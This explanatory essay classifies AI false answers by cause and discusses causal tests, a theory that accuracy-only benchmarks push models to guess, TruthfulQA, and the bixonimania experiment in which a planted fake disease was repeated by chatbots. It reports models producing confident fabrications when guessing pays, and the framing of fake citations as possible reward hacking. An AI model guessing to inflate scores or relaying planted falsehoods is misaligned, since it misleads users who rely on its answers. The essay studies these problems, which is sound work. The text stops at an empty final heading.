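# Sorting AI falsehoods by origin: fabrication, stale knowledge, inherited error and misreasoning

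## What can make an AI's answer false, and what does it take to show the cause?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and some of their answers are false. Researchers commonly call these answers "hallucinations", but they disagree about what the word covers. The plainer term *false answer* means any output that asserts something untrue, whatever its cause.

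An AI's answer can be false for several reasons. The model may have no information on the subject, or its information may be out of date or wrong from the start. It may reason badly from correct facts, or a search tool may give it the wrong page. These errors look much the same to the reader, who sees a fluent and confident sentence each time, but they need different fixes. Newer documents can correct an out-of-date answer but not a mistake in arithmetic.

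### How a model comes to give an answer

A model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on text from websites, books and articles, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. Facts enter the weights as a by-product, because a network that has stored the name of France's capital is better at predicting the word after "The capital of France is". Information stored in the weights is called *parametric knowledge*. Nobody can read it like a database, and it carries no reliable label of where a fact came from or when it was true. The training text ends at a date called the *knowledge cutoff*, and the weights hold no information about later events until developers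 train the model again.

After this stage, a network continues text but isn't specifically trained to answer questions. Developers therefore tune it, first on examples of questions with good answers and then on human judgements of its responses, to make it more likely to produce the kinds of response people rate highly. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, point to a weakness in the original training, where the usual objective favours the most probable next token and does not explicitly penalise factual mistakes.

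The network processes a user's question layer by layer, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *hidden state*. The last layer produces probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The pick often involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Many products also search the web or a company's files for documents and add what they find to the model's input along with the question. This use of outside documents is called *retrieval*, while a model's use of its own parametric knowledge is called *recall*.

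### Five causes

*Fabrication* is a false answer that a model generates without stored information to support it. For example, a model asked for the population of Atlantis can give a specific number even though the city does not exist (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, *Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2026).

An *inherited error* is a falsehood that a model repeats from its training text. Alansari and Luqman give the example of the claim that Thomas Edison alone invented the light bulb. This claim appears so often in simplified histories that a model is prone to repeat it.

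*Stale knowledge* is stored information that was once true but no longer is. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, gives the hypothetical example of a model whose training text ended in September 2023. When someone asks it in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names the Tokyo games of 2021 instead of Paris.

*Misreasoning* is drawing a false conclusion from correct premises. For example, a model that answers 50 when asked for 5 + 5 × 5 has every number it needs in the question but adds before it multiplies.

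*Retrieval failure* is an error made when a system searches for, selects or reads outside documents. A wrong page can lead a model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without the page, because text in the prompt can override what the model learned in training. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) call this "contextual override" in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*.

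### What the published classifications sort

The research literature already has plenty of classifications, but many do not distinguish what is wrong with an output from what produced it, so they may not identify the cause.

Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses "hallucination" for plausible content that is factually incorrect or fabricated, and lists fourteen types of it before turning to causes in the data, the model and the prompt. Some types resemble causes. "Temporal disorientation" is a type and outdated training data is a cause, just as "logical inconsistencies" is a type and a lack of reasoning is a cause. However, the type of an error does not reliably show its cause. Cossio's example of temporal disorientation is the statement that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016, when the prize went to Bob Dylan.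 The statement was never true, so it cannot be stale knowledge and may well be a fabrication.

Alansari and Luqman define a hallucination as fluent text that is inaccurate or lacks external support. They also begin with types: output that contradicts a source document, output that adds things the source does not contain, and output that contradicts facts about the world. They then assign causes to six stages of development, from data collection to everyday use. But their definitions of the types also include causes. They write that a "factual contradiction" typically arises from conflicting training data, confusion between entities or a failure to keep track of the context. They list the Edison claim among the causes, as an "imitative falsehood", although it contradicts the world and so belongs among the types. Labeling an answer "contradicts the world" does not identify where it came from.

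Bang and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in its input, and they treat truth as a separate matter. Under this definition, the Tokyo answer is false but not a hallucination. The same is true of any falsehood that some part of the training text supports, including inherited errors. This comes closer to sorting by origin, but it requires knowing what the training text contained.

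Researchers seem to want AI falsehoods sorted by origin. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination. The dimension with the most support, from 19 of the 24, was whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has.

### The counterfactual test

Courts have long used the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) takes this test as a starting point. Under the same test, an investigator has shown a cause of a false answer when changing that cause alone would have removed the error.

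To show what caused an error, it is important to change only the suspected cause. If engineers retrain a model on newer text, rewrite its instructions and add a search tool, and the error goes away, they won't know which change fixed it. One advantage of testing language models is that, while a court can't rerun a car crash with better brakes, an engineer with enough access can rerun a question with one thing changed.

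Because software samples answers with some randomness, a single rerun proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a version of the test, by the philosopher David Lewis, that accounts for chance. In this version, an event depends causally on an earlier one if the event would have been much less likely without it. Suppose a wrong name appears in 70 of 100 runs when a certain web page is in the input, and in 4 of 100 when it is not. The page is then a cause of the wrong name in a typical run, even though the error sometimes occurs without it.

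### One wrong name, five histories

In a hypothetical case, someone asks a chatbot in 2026 who directs the Harwick Museum. The director is Joseph Keane, but the chatbot answers "Anna Brandt". Any of the five causes could have produced that name.

The training text may never have mentioned who runs the museum, so the model made up a plausible name (fabrication). A local newspaper may have mistaken Brandt, the deputy, for the director, and other sites may have copied the mistake into pages that became training text (inherited error). Brandt may have been director until 2024, and nearly all the training text may date from before then (stale knowledge). The model may have learned that Keane began a five-year term in 2022 and that Brandt will succeed him, then wrongly concluded that the term is over (misreasoning). Or the chatbot may have searched the web and found a page about another town's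 Harwick Museum, which Brandt does direct (retrieval failure).

| Cause | The single change that would remove Brandt's name | What an investigator needs to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Add text naming Keane to training data that never linked Brandt with the post | Training data and the means to retrain |
| Inherited error | Correct the newspaper's mistake and its copies | Training data and the means to retrain |
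| Stale knowledge | Extend the training text past Keane's appointment | Training data and the means to retrain |
| Misreasoning | Correct the sum about the five-year term and leave the stored facts as they are | The model's written steps, or access to its hidden states |
| Retrieval failure | Swap the wrong museum's page for the right one | The system's logs and a way to rerun the question |

The table omits an easier change, typing "Joseph Keane is the director" into the chat, because this would probably correct the answer in all five histories and so give no evidence about the cause. The change has to undo the suspected fault, and even then it may need a second check. For example, adding training text about Keane could correct an inherited error as well as a fabrication, so to show fabrication the investigator must also establish that no training document named Brandt as director.

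Stale knowledge and inherited error are especially similar. In both, the training text named Brandt and the model reproduced the name. They differ only in whether the documents were true when written. That is a fact about the museum, so inspecting the model's weights may not reveal it.

### Where the test runs into trouble

Several causes may act together. In one version of Halpern's example, a forest fire needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Removing either would have prevented the fire, so each passes the test. The museum answer could have the same structure if the weights hold Brandt's name from before 2024 and a web search that should have corrected it finds nothing useful. Either newer training text or a working search would have prevented the error, so it is a mistake to ask which was *the* cause. Lamba and colleagues conclude from their survey that errors rarely arise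 from one isolated mechanism, and Pesaranghader and Li say their taxonomy of causes is not meant to assign a single root cause to each error.

Removing one suspected cause at a time fails as a test when either of two causes would have been enough. In Halpern's other version of the fire, the match and the lightning could each have burned the forest alone. The forest still burns if either one is removed, so the test identifies no cause. The same problem arises if a chatbot's training text and the page it retrieves both name Brandt. Halpern's revised definition counts the lightning and the match together as the cause, and each as part of it. In practice, this means changing suspected causes in combination as well as one at a time, and five suspected causes already make ten pairs.

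In an asymmetric variant, which philosophers call preemption, one cause produces the effect before a backup can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's would have broken it, so the but-for test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause. Halpern's solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, and then ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown. Similarly, a model might copy Brandt's name from the page when it would have recalled the same name from its weights had the page been missing. To show that the page caused the answer, an investigator would have to remove it while keeping recall as inactive as it actually was. That requires control over the model's hidden states, which users don't have in a chat window.

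Causes also lie at different levels. The philosopher Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes the triggering cause of an event from its structuring causes. Moving a mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while hardware and programming are the reason that moving the one moves the other. Similarly, the user's question triggers the answer "Anna Brandt", and the state of the weights is a structuring cause. If the name is a fabrication, the weights explain it in more than one way. They lack a fact, and a model with that fact would have answered "Joseph Keane". They also carry an incentive to guess, since tuning can encourage definitive answers where a model lacks the knowledge, as Alansari and Luqman note. Without that push, a model might have replied that it did not know.

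Both explanations pass the counterfactual test, and both can be true. The answer was Brandt rather than Keane because a fact was missing, and the AI gave a name at all because of the incentive. The five causes in the table all explain an individual answer by a fault in some piece of information or some step. Incentives and network design are less direct causes that can underlie any of the five.

### What each kind of evidence requires

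Most people who meet a false answer have only the output to examine. They can repeat the question, reword it, or ask for the premises one at a time. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports tests of the last kind, which put the relevant facts to a model separately. Right answers on the parts and a wrong answer on the whole point to a failure in using the facts. In the museum example, one would ask when Keane's term began and how long it runs. Public records also help. If there is reason to think the name came from training text, a dated list of the museum's directors separates stale knowledge from an inherited error without access to the model. But it is hard to establish that the name came from training text. Kim and colleagues observe that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge, since the fact may be absent or may be stored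 but out of reach. The second possibility is a *recall failure*, and in the output it can look exactly like a fabrication.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its hidden states. They can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as correctness from those states, or they can alter the states and see how the answer changes. Pesaranghader and Li note that anyone with open weights can also directly compute a model's probability distribution over possible next tokens, while users of a closed model must estimate it by sampling many answers. Researchers still can't tell from the weights which document a name came from.

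An investigator needs the training data to tell whether the model invented the name or learned it. Finding no text that connects Brandt with the museum supports fabrication. If a search does turn up such text, the model could have learned the name there, but the search does not prove that it did. The strict test is to retrain the model without those documents. This is far too expensive to repeat for every error in a large model, so researchers estimate the effect with methods such as influence functions. Outsiders often cannot even search the training data. Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination depends on what the training text contains, and part of their benchmark assumes that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia.

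Showing that a retrieval failure caused a false answer takes the system's logs, which record the search query, the pages that came back, the page the model read and the steps that followed. *AgentHallu* (2026) tests whether AI judges given such step-by-step records can find where an error began. Among retrieval errors, the judges had the most trouble with those that began with a badly chosen query, because the later steps that go wrong as a result are easy to mistake for the origin. The museum case would be simpler, because one line of the log would show that the page was about the other Harwick.

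## Why do models invent facts they were never taught?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) present a mathematical theory of fabrication in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that the first stage of training makes a model produce plausible falsehoods even if the training text contains none, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing. They use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, which is broader than fabrication, but their main example is a fabrication. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

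### From generating statements to judging them

The first half of the argument compares generating valid statements with labelling a given statement valid or invalid. Generating is in a sense harder, because a model that produces only valid statements must in effect have ruled out the invalid ones. So a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones too.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise with an imaginary test. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn from the training text in proportion to how often they occur there. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible errors, a statement counts as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The researchers prove that, for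 any model:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Here δ is a weaker check that measures the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source of the training text.

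The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a judge can make. The first is accepting a falsehood, which happens when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model generates that falsehood at least twice as often as it appears there. The second is rejecting a true statement, which happens when the model gives it a probability below 1/E. If the model is well calibrated, it gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the source. At most V of these statements are true, and each gets no more than 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E of that total and the rest must go to falsehoods.

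Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it judges every date invalid. Its only mistake is on the true date, which makes up half the test, so its judging error rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives a generation error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

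A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the formula, because such a model is very badly calibrated. It puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in ordinary text, so δ is close to 1 and the minimum error rate the formula guarantees falls to zero. But the first stage of training does not produce such a model. If δ were above zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make improvements that simple.

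The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors and that every plausible response is either valid or wrong. A second version, for questions and answers, also assumes that the training text consists of ideal dialogues with the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, but they expect error rates to be even higher where the assumption fails. The result doesn't depend on how the network works, or on its predicting one word at a time. The bound is informative only where plausible errors far outnumber valid answers. For a yes-or-no question, the ratio of valid answers to errors (V/E) is 1, which makes the bound uninformative, and the researchers need a separate theorem for multiple choice.

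### Facts that appear only once

The formula predicts errors wherever a model cannot tell valid outputs from invalid ones. A model can learn the patterns of spelling and grammar and use them to judge words and sentences it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues call facts without such patterns, like birthdays, "arbitrary". They treat these facts as random and independent of one another, so learning a million birthdays does not help a model predict another. The name of a small museum's director is arbitrary in much the same way.

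Predicting an error rate requires knowing how many such facts the training text lacks. Nobody can count them directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share from the facts that appear exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in a sample, many more probably don't appear at all. The *singleton rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of statements in the sample.

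Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of people's birthdays. For 200 million of them, the text mentions that person's birthday only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. The other 800 million repeat the birthdays of better-known people. Another birthday statement drawn from the same sources would have about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the training text never gave. A well-calibrated model produces statements about such people just as often, and each date it gives for them has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. About 19.9% of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

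The theorem guarantees less than this. It subtracts three amounts: 2/364, because the number of wrong dates is limited; a term for sampling luck, which shrinks as the sample grows; and δ. With a billion statements and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.9%, with 99% probability. With only a million, the sampling term alone is nearly 12 percentage points, and the guarantee falls to about 8%.

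The errors in the theorem concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text, so the singleton rate is not the share of facts a model gets wrong because they appeared only once. To show that the bound is nearly tight, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorises every birthday in its training text, including those that appear only once, and guesses the rest. Its false answers are fabrications in the strict sense. A real network may also fail to store or recall a fact that appeared once, but the theorem does not cover that source of error.

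Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, that adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't help either. A well-calibrated model would abstain as often as the text does and invent dates the rest of the time.

The theory extends a result from Kalai and Vempala (2023). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* linked a calibrated model's error rate to the facts missing from its training text, but did not include questions or the option to abstain. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested that link in controlled simulations and found that false output rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less well calibrated by giving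 extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which halved the rate of false output in some cases. Because this change to calibration reduced errors, the experiment supports the theory's account of the cause, though only in a simplified setting.

### Errors with other origins

Kalai and colleagues list missing facts as one of several reasons for error. Their classification by cause partly matches the five causes of false answers.

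| Source of error | Example | Nearest of the five causes |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts | A birthday that the training text never gives | Fabrication |
| A model too weak for the pattern | Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | Misreasoning |
| Computational hardness | Decrypting a message that no feasible computation can decrypt | Fabrication, if the model answers anyway |
| Shift between training and use | Asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier | Misreasoning |
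| Errors in the training text | Common misconceptions | Inherited error |

Stale knowledge has no row of its own. It could count as a shift between training and use, because the world has changed since the text was written, but the researchers illustrate that kind of shift with a trick question. They discuss retrieval mainly to point out that a model still gains by guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

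Kalai and colleagues use a counting example to choose between two possible causes of an error. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the word contains one. The question may have been unlike anything in its training text, or the model may have been poorly suited to the task because it processes the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3's poor fit to the task was probably the greater factor. This informal counterfactual test assumes that the two models had similar training data.

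Models are notorious for inventing references, which is harder to explain. People usually mention a published work many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once in the training text) should be low, and models should seldom get references wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a model can invent a reference even when the real one was in its training text. The theory does not settle whether the network failed to store the title or failed to recall it.

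### Tests that reward a guess

The theory so far concerns a model that has been through only the first stage of training. Developers then tune it, which could teach it to say "I don't know". The second half of the argument is about why tuned models still guess.

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model tuned or selected for its score should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

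Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show how scoring by accuracy alone affects rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer most of the rest. On accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it gave more than three times as many false answers.

They then repeated the test, adding the scoring rule to each question and telling the models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini, which had declined about 62% of the questions in the first run, almost stopped abstaining. Its correct answers rose by only about 6 percentage points, to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, while its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. The weights were the same in both runs, so the added instruction accounts for the extra false answers. The model evidently lacked most of the answers it had first declined to give,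 or could not recall them, and the instruction led it to guess instead of abstaining. However, the models received this instruction at the time of use. The claim that benchmark scores push models towards guessing during development depends on developers optimising for those scores, which this experiment did not test.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a wrong answer should score −3, a right answer 1 and "I don't know" 0. The expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 for a model that is 80% sure, and −0.6 for one that is 60% sure. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which gives 1 point for 50% and 9 points for 90%. Such penalties are old, but the researchers want them stated openly and built into the main tests, because a few separate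 tests for false answers have little influence when dozens of others reward guessing.

Researchers tested how scoring rules affect the value of a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, so a developer who wanted a high score would reject it. With an openly stated penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models also gained. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

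### Does a model have to invent?

Some theorists have concluded that false answers are inevitable. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model can avoid all false statements only if every statement it generates was in its training text. Most unseen statements are false, and by assumption the training text doesn't help identify the true ones. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements therefore puts most of it on false ones, and a model that concentrates it on a single unseen statement almost certainly picks a false one.

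But this framework doesn't include questions that a model can decline. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, makes the same point: false answers are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Das and Srivastava acknowledge that feedback on a model's output may reduce its errors even while it continues to say new things. Their proof holds for any model that says new things, whether or not it is well calibrated, but it leaves out both feedback and the option to abstain. Developers can supply both when they tune a chatbot. To be useful as well as safe, though, a chatbot would have to abstain selectively, which requires some internal signal of what it does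 not know.

A different argument for inevitability comes from the theory of computation and concerns whether any model can be right on an infinite set of inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that some errors will always remain, but proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make them arbitrarily rare. It concludes that when false answers are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm. This is a fair reply to the claim that errors are innate, but the proof does not show that anyone could assemble the data.

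*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out a problem for assigning causes, which is that Kalai and colleagues name both a missing ability and an incentive to guess but do not separate the two empirically. The study therefore compares questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply looks different in each case.

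Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce false answers but objects that they would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. Openly stating the penalty for a wrong answer would partly address this, since a model could learn to guess when the stakes are low and abstain when they are high. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be. Someone therefore has to choose a default threshold, and a developer who fears losing users has a reason to set it low.

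### How often leading models guess

Some tests already penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions across fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

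In autumn 2026 the rate varied widely among leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

Knowing more does not by itself make a model guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 46. About 22% of its answers were therefore wrong, which is roughly two-thirds of the questions it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, although its figures imply that it got only about 59% right, because it got only 5% wrong. A low rate of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get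 right doesn't require much knowledge either, since a model that never answered anything would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

These differences fit the view that guessing depends on how developers build and tune a model as well as on what it knows. But the rate does not show why any particular answer was wrong. A model that repeats an error from its training text, or gives a fact that has since changed, may have stored information that supports its answer, but the test counts that answer the same as an invention. Models also fail on different questions. The 32% that Claude Fable 5.1 did not answer correctly may be harder, or more likely to prompt a confident mistake, than the roughly 41% that Gemini 4 Carbon missed.

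Asking a model different types of questions can help narrow down the cause of its false answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) combines questions about made-up subjects, events after the knowledge cutoff, and facts that are hard for a model to access with questions that lack necessary context. A specific answer about a made-up person is very probably a fabrication, since there is no true record of that person to misremember or to go out of date. A wrong answer about a real but obscure person could be a fabrication, an inherited error or a recall failure.

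## How do errors in training text become errors in answers?

Kalai and colleagues' main theorem about fabrication assumes training text without errors, but real training text contains superstitions, misprints, jokes and fiction. Training rewards a network for predicting a common false sentence just as it does for a true one. Developers filter the text first, but *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) points out that the filters look for things like spam and toxic language, so plausible false sentences can get through.

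### Common misconceptions

The classic test for inherited errors is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans call a model's false answer an *imitative falsehood* if the kind of text the model trained on makes that answer likely. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. They contrast this with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A model that fits its training text more closely should get better at multiplication but repeat the misconception about knuckles more often.

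Larger models fit their training text better, and in 2021 they did worse on these questions. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

As the mirror example shows, the scoring counts any answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a small model can do well by saying nothing of substance. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasion was impossible. The best score on the main test was 58%, compared with 94% for a person, and it came from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. Changing the prompt made GPT-3 more or less truthful but had no significant effect on how many of its answers were both true and informative, so the helpful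 prompt seems to have made it more cautious rather than better informed.

Odd wording could also have caused the errors, especially as Lin and colleagues had dropped draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Wording therefore probably doesn't explain most of the errors, but the counterfactual test requires changing the training text, and none of these checks did that.

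Newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, soon did better but still scored far below humans. The decline with size was therefore specific to a particular generation of models and how developers trained them. Later scores are harder to interpret because the questions and answers are public, so a model may have trained on them. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of open French and English models, reports that deliberately including benchmark test data late in the training of some versions influenced their results. A high score on TruthfulQA could similarly mean that a model has memorised corrections to these particular misconceptions. Models still repeat other misconceptions. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review, describes models reproducing familiar arguments against vaccines and adding scientific-sounding reasons.

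Inherited errors can come from writers who weren't mistaken, as when a model repeats fiction as fact. GPT-3 answered that all AIs currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022 a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer, then searched for the phrase and found more papers containing it, most with authors from Iran.

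Magazinov suspected a scanning error. In a two-column article from 1959, the word "vegetative" is directly across from "electron microscopy", so software that ignored the gap between the columns would produce "vegetative electron microscopy". In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) identified two papers from the 1950s in which misread columns produce the phrase. The scans show that this error can happen, but they don't show that every later use of the phrase came from them.

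A second mistake may have produced the phrase independently. Two Iranian papers used it in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Snoswell and colleagues say the phrase was apparently a translation error. GPT-3 can't have produced the phrase in those papers, since OpenAI did not release it until 2020.

To test whether AI models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. When they tested GPT-3.5, a later version, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase. A model is very unlikely to produce the same nonsense phrase by chance, so this is strong evidence that GPT-3 learned it from its training text. However, a model that can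 complete a badly scanned page from memory might still never recommend the technique to a chemist.

To find where the text came from, Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew of the models' training data. They concluded that the "most likely" source was Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. GPT-3 trained on a filtered version of it, whereas GPT-2 trained on a different collection, WebText. The inference is reasonable, but GPT-3 was also more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more. A proper test would require retraining GPT-3 without the pages that contain the phrase, but OpenAI doesn't disclose exactly what GPT-3 trained on.

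It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the phrase's spread. The phrase became more common in the 2020s and had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025. Authors may have picked it up from AI writing tools, mistranslated "scanning", or copied from one another. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" but later issued a correction.

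### Bixonimania

In April 2026 *Nature* published a feature, "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real", about an experiment with a deliberately planted error. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team published the first of two blog posts about it in mid-March 2024, and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) followed in late April and early May.

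The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. As Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. One of the papers included a statement that it was entirely made up.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats *Nature*'s examples of what chatbots wrote in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

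Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text travels from the web through Common Crawl into a model's training. But that route is too slow to explain the first answers. Training a large model takes weeks or months, according to Stuff, and companies do it in batches. For a model to have learned about bixonimania this way, a company would have had to finish training, tune and release it within about six weeks of the first blog post. A live search could have found the post as soon as a search engine had indexed it.

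Live search is the most likely route for Copilot. Copilot grew out of Bing Chat, and Microsoft's *"Search the web" for up-to-date OpenAI chat responses* contrasts Bing Chat with ChatGPT on questions about events after a model's training. But Copilot's sentence contains no detail from the planted texts. Some of the questions put to the chatbots named the disease, and a model given only the name could have made up that sentence.

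Gemini's answer mentions blue light, a detail from the planted texts. This suggests it came from live search, unless the question had already mentioned blue light, as some of the team's questions did.

ChatGPT's source, web search or training data, is the hardest to determine. A chatbot that can search may not do so, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web, so why don't they?* describes chatbots' decisions about when to search as inconsistent. ChatGPT was still suggesting the disease in 2025, and by then newer models could have trained on the planted texts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, has training data up to December 2025.

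The strongest evidence comes from answers in which a chatbot named the disease when the user had only described symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström got such answers after the chatbot had ruled out conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. A model can't plausibly invent the same made-up word, so the name must have come from the planted texts or from something that cited them. To check whether it came through training or web search, an investigator could switch off search and describe the symptoms again. If the name still appeared, the model had learned it in training, but if it appeared only with search on, the error would be a retrieval failure. On the dates alone, the April 2024 answers are much better evidence of retrieval failure than of inherited error.

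### Planting falsehoods under controlled conditions

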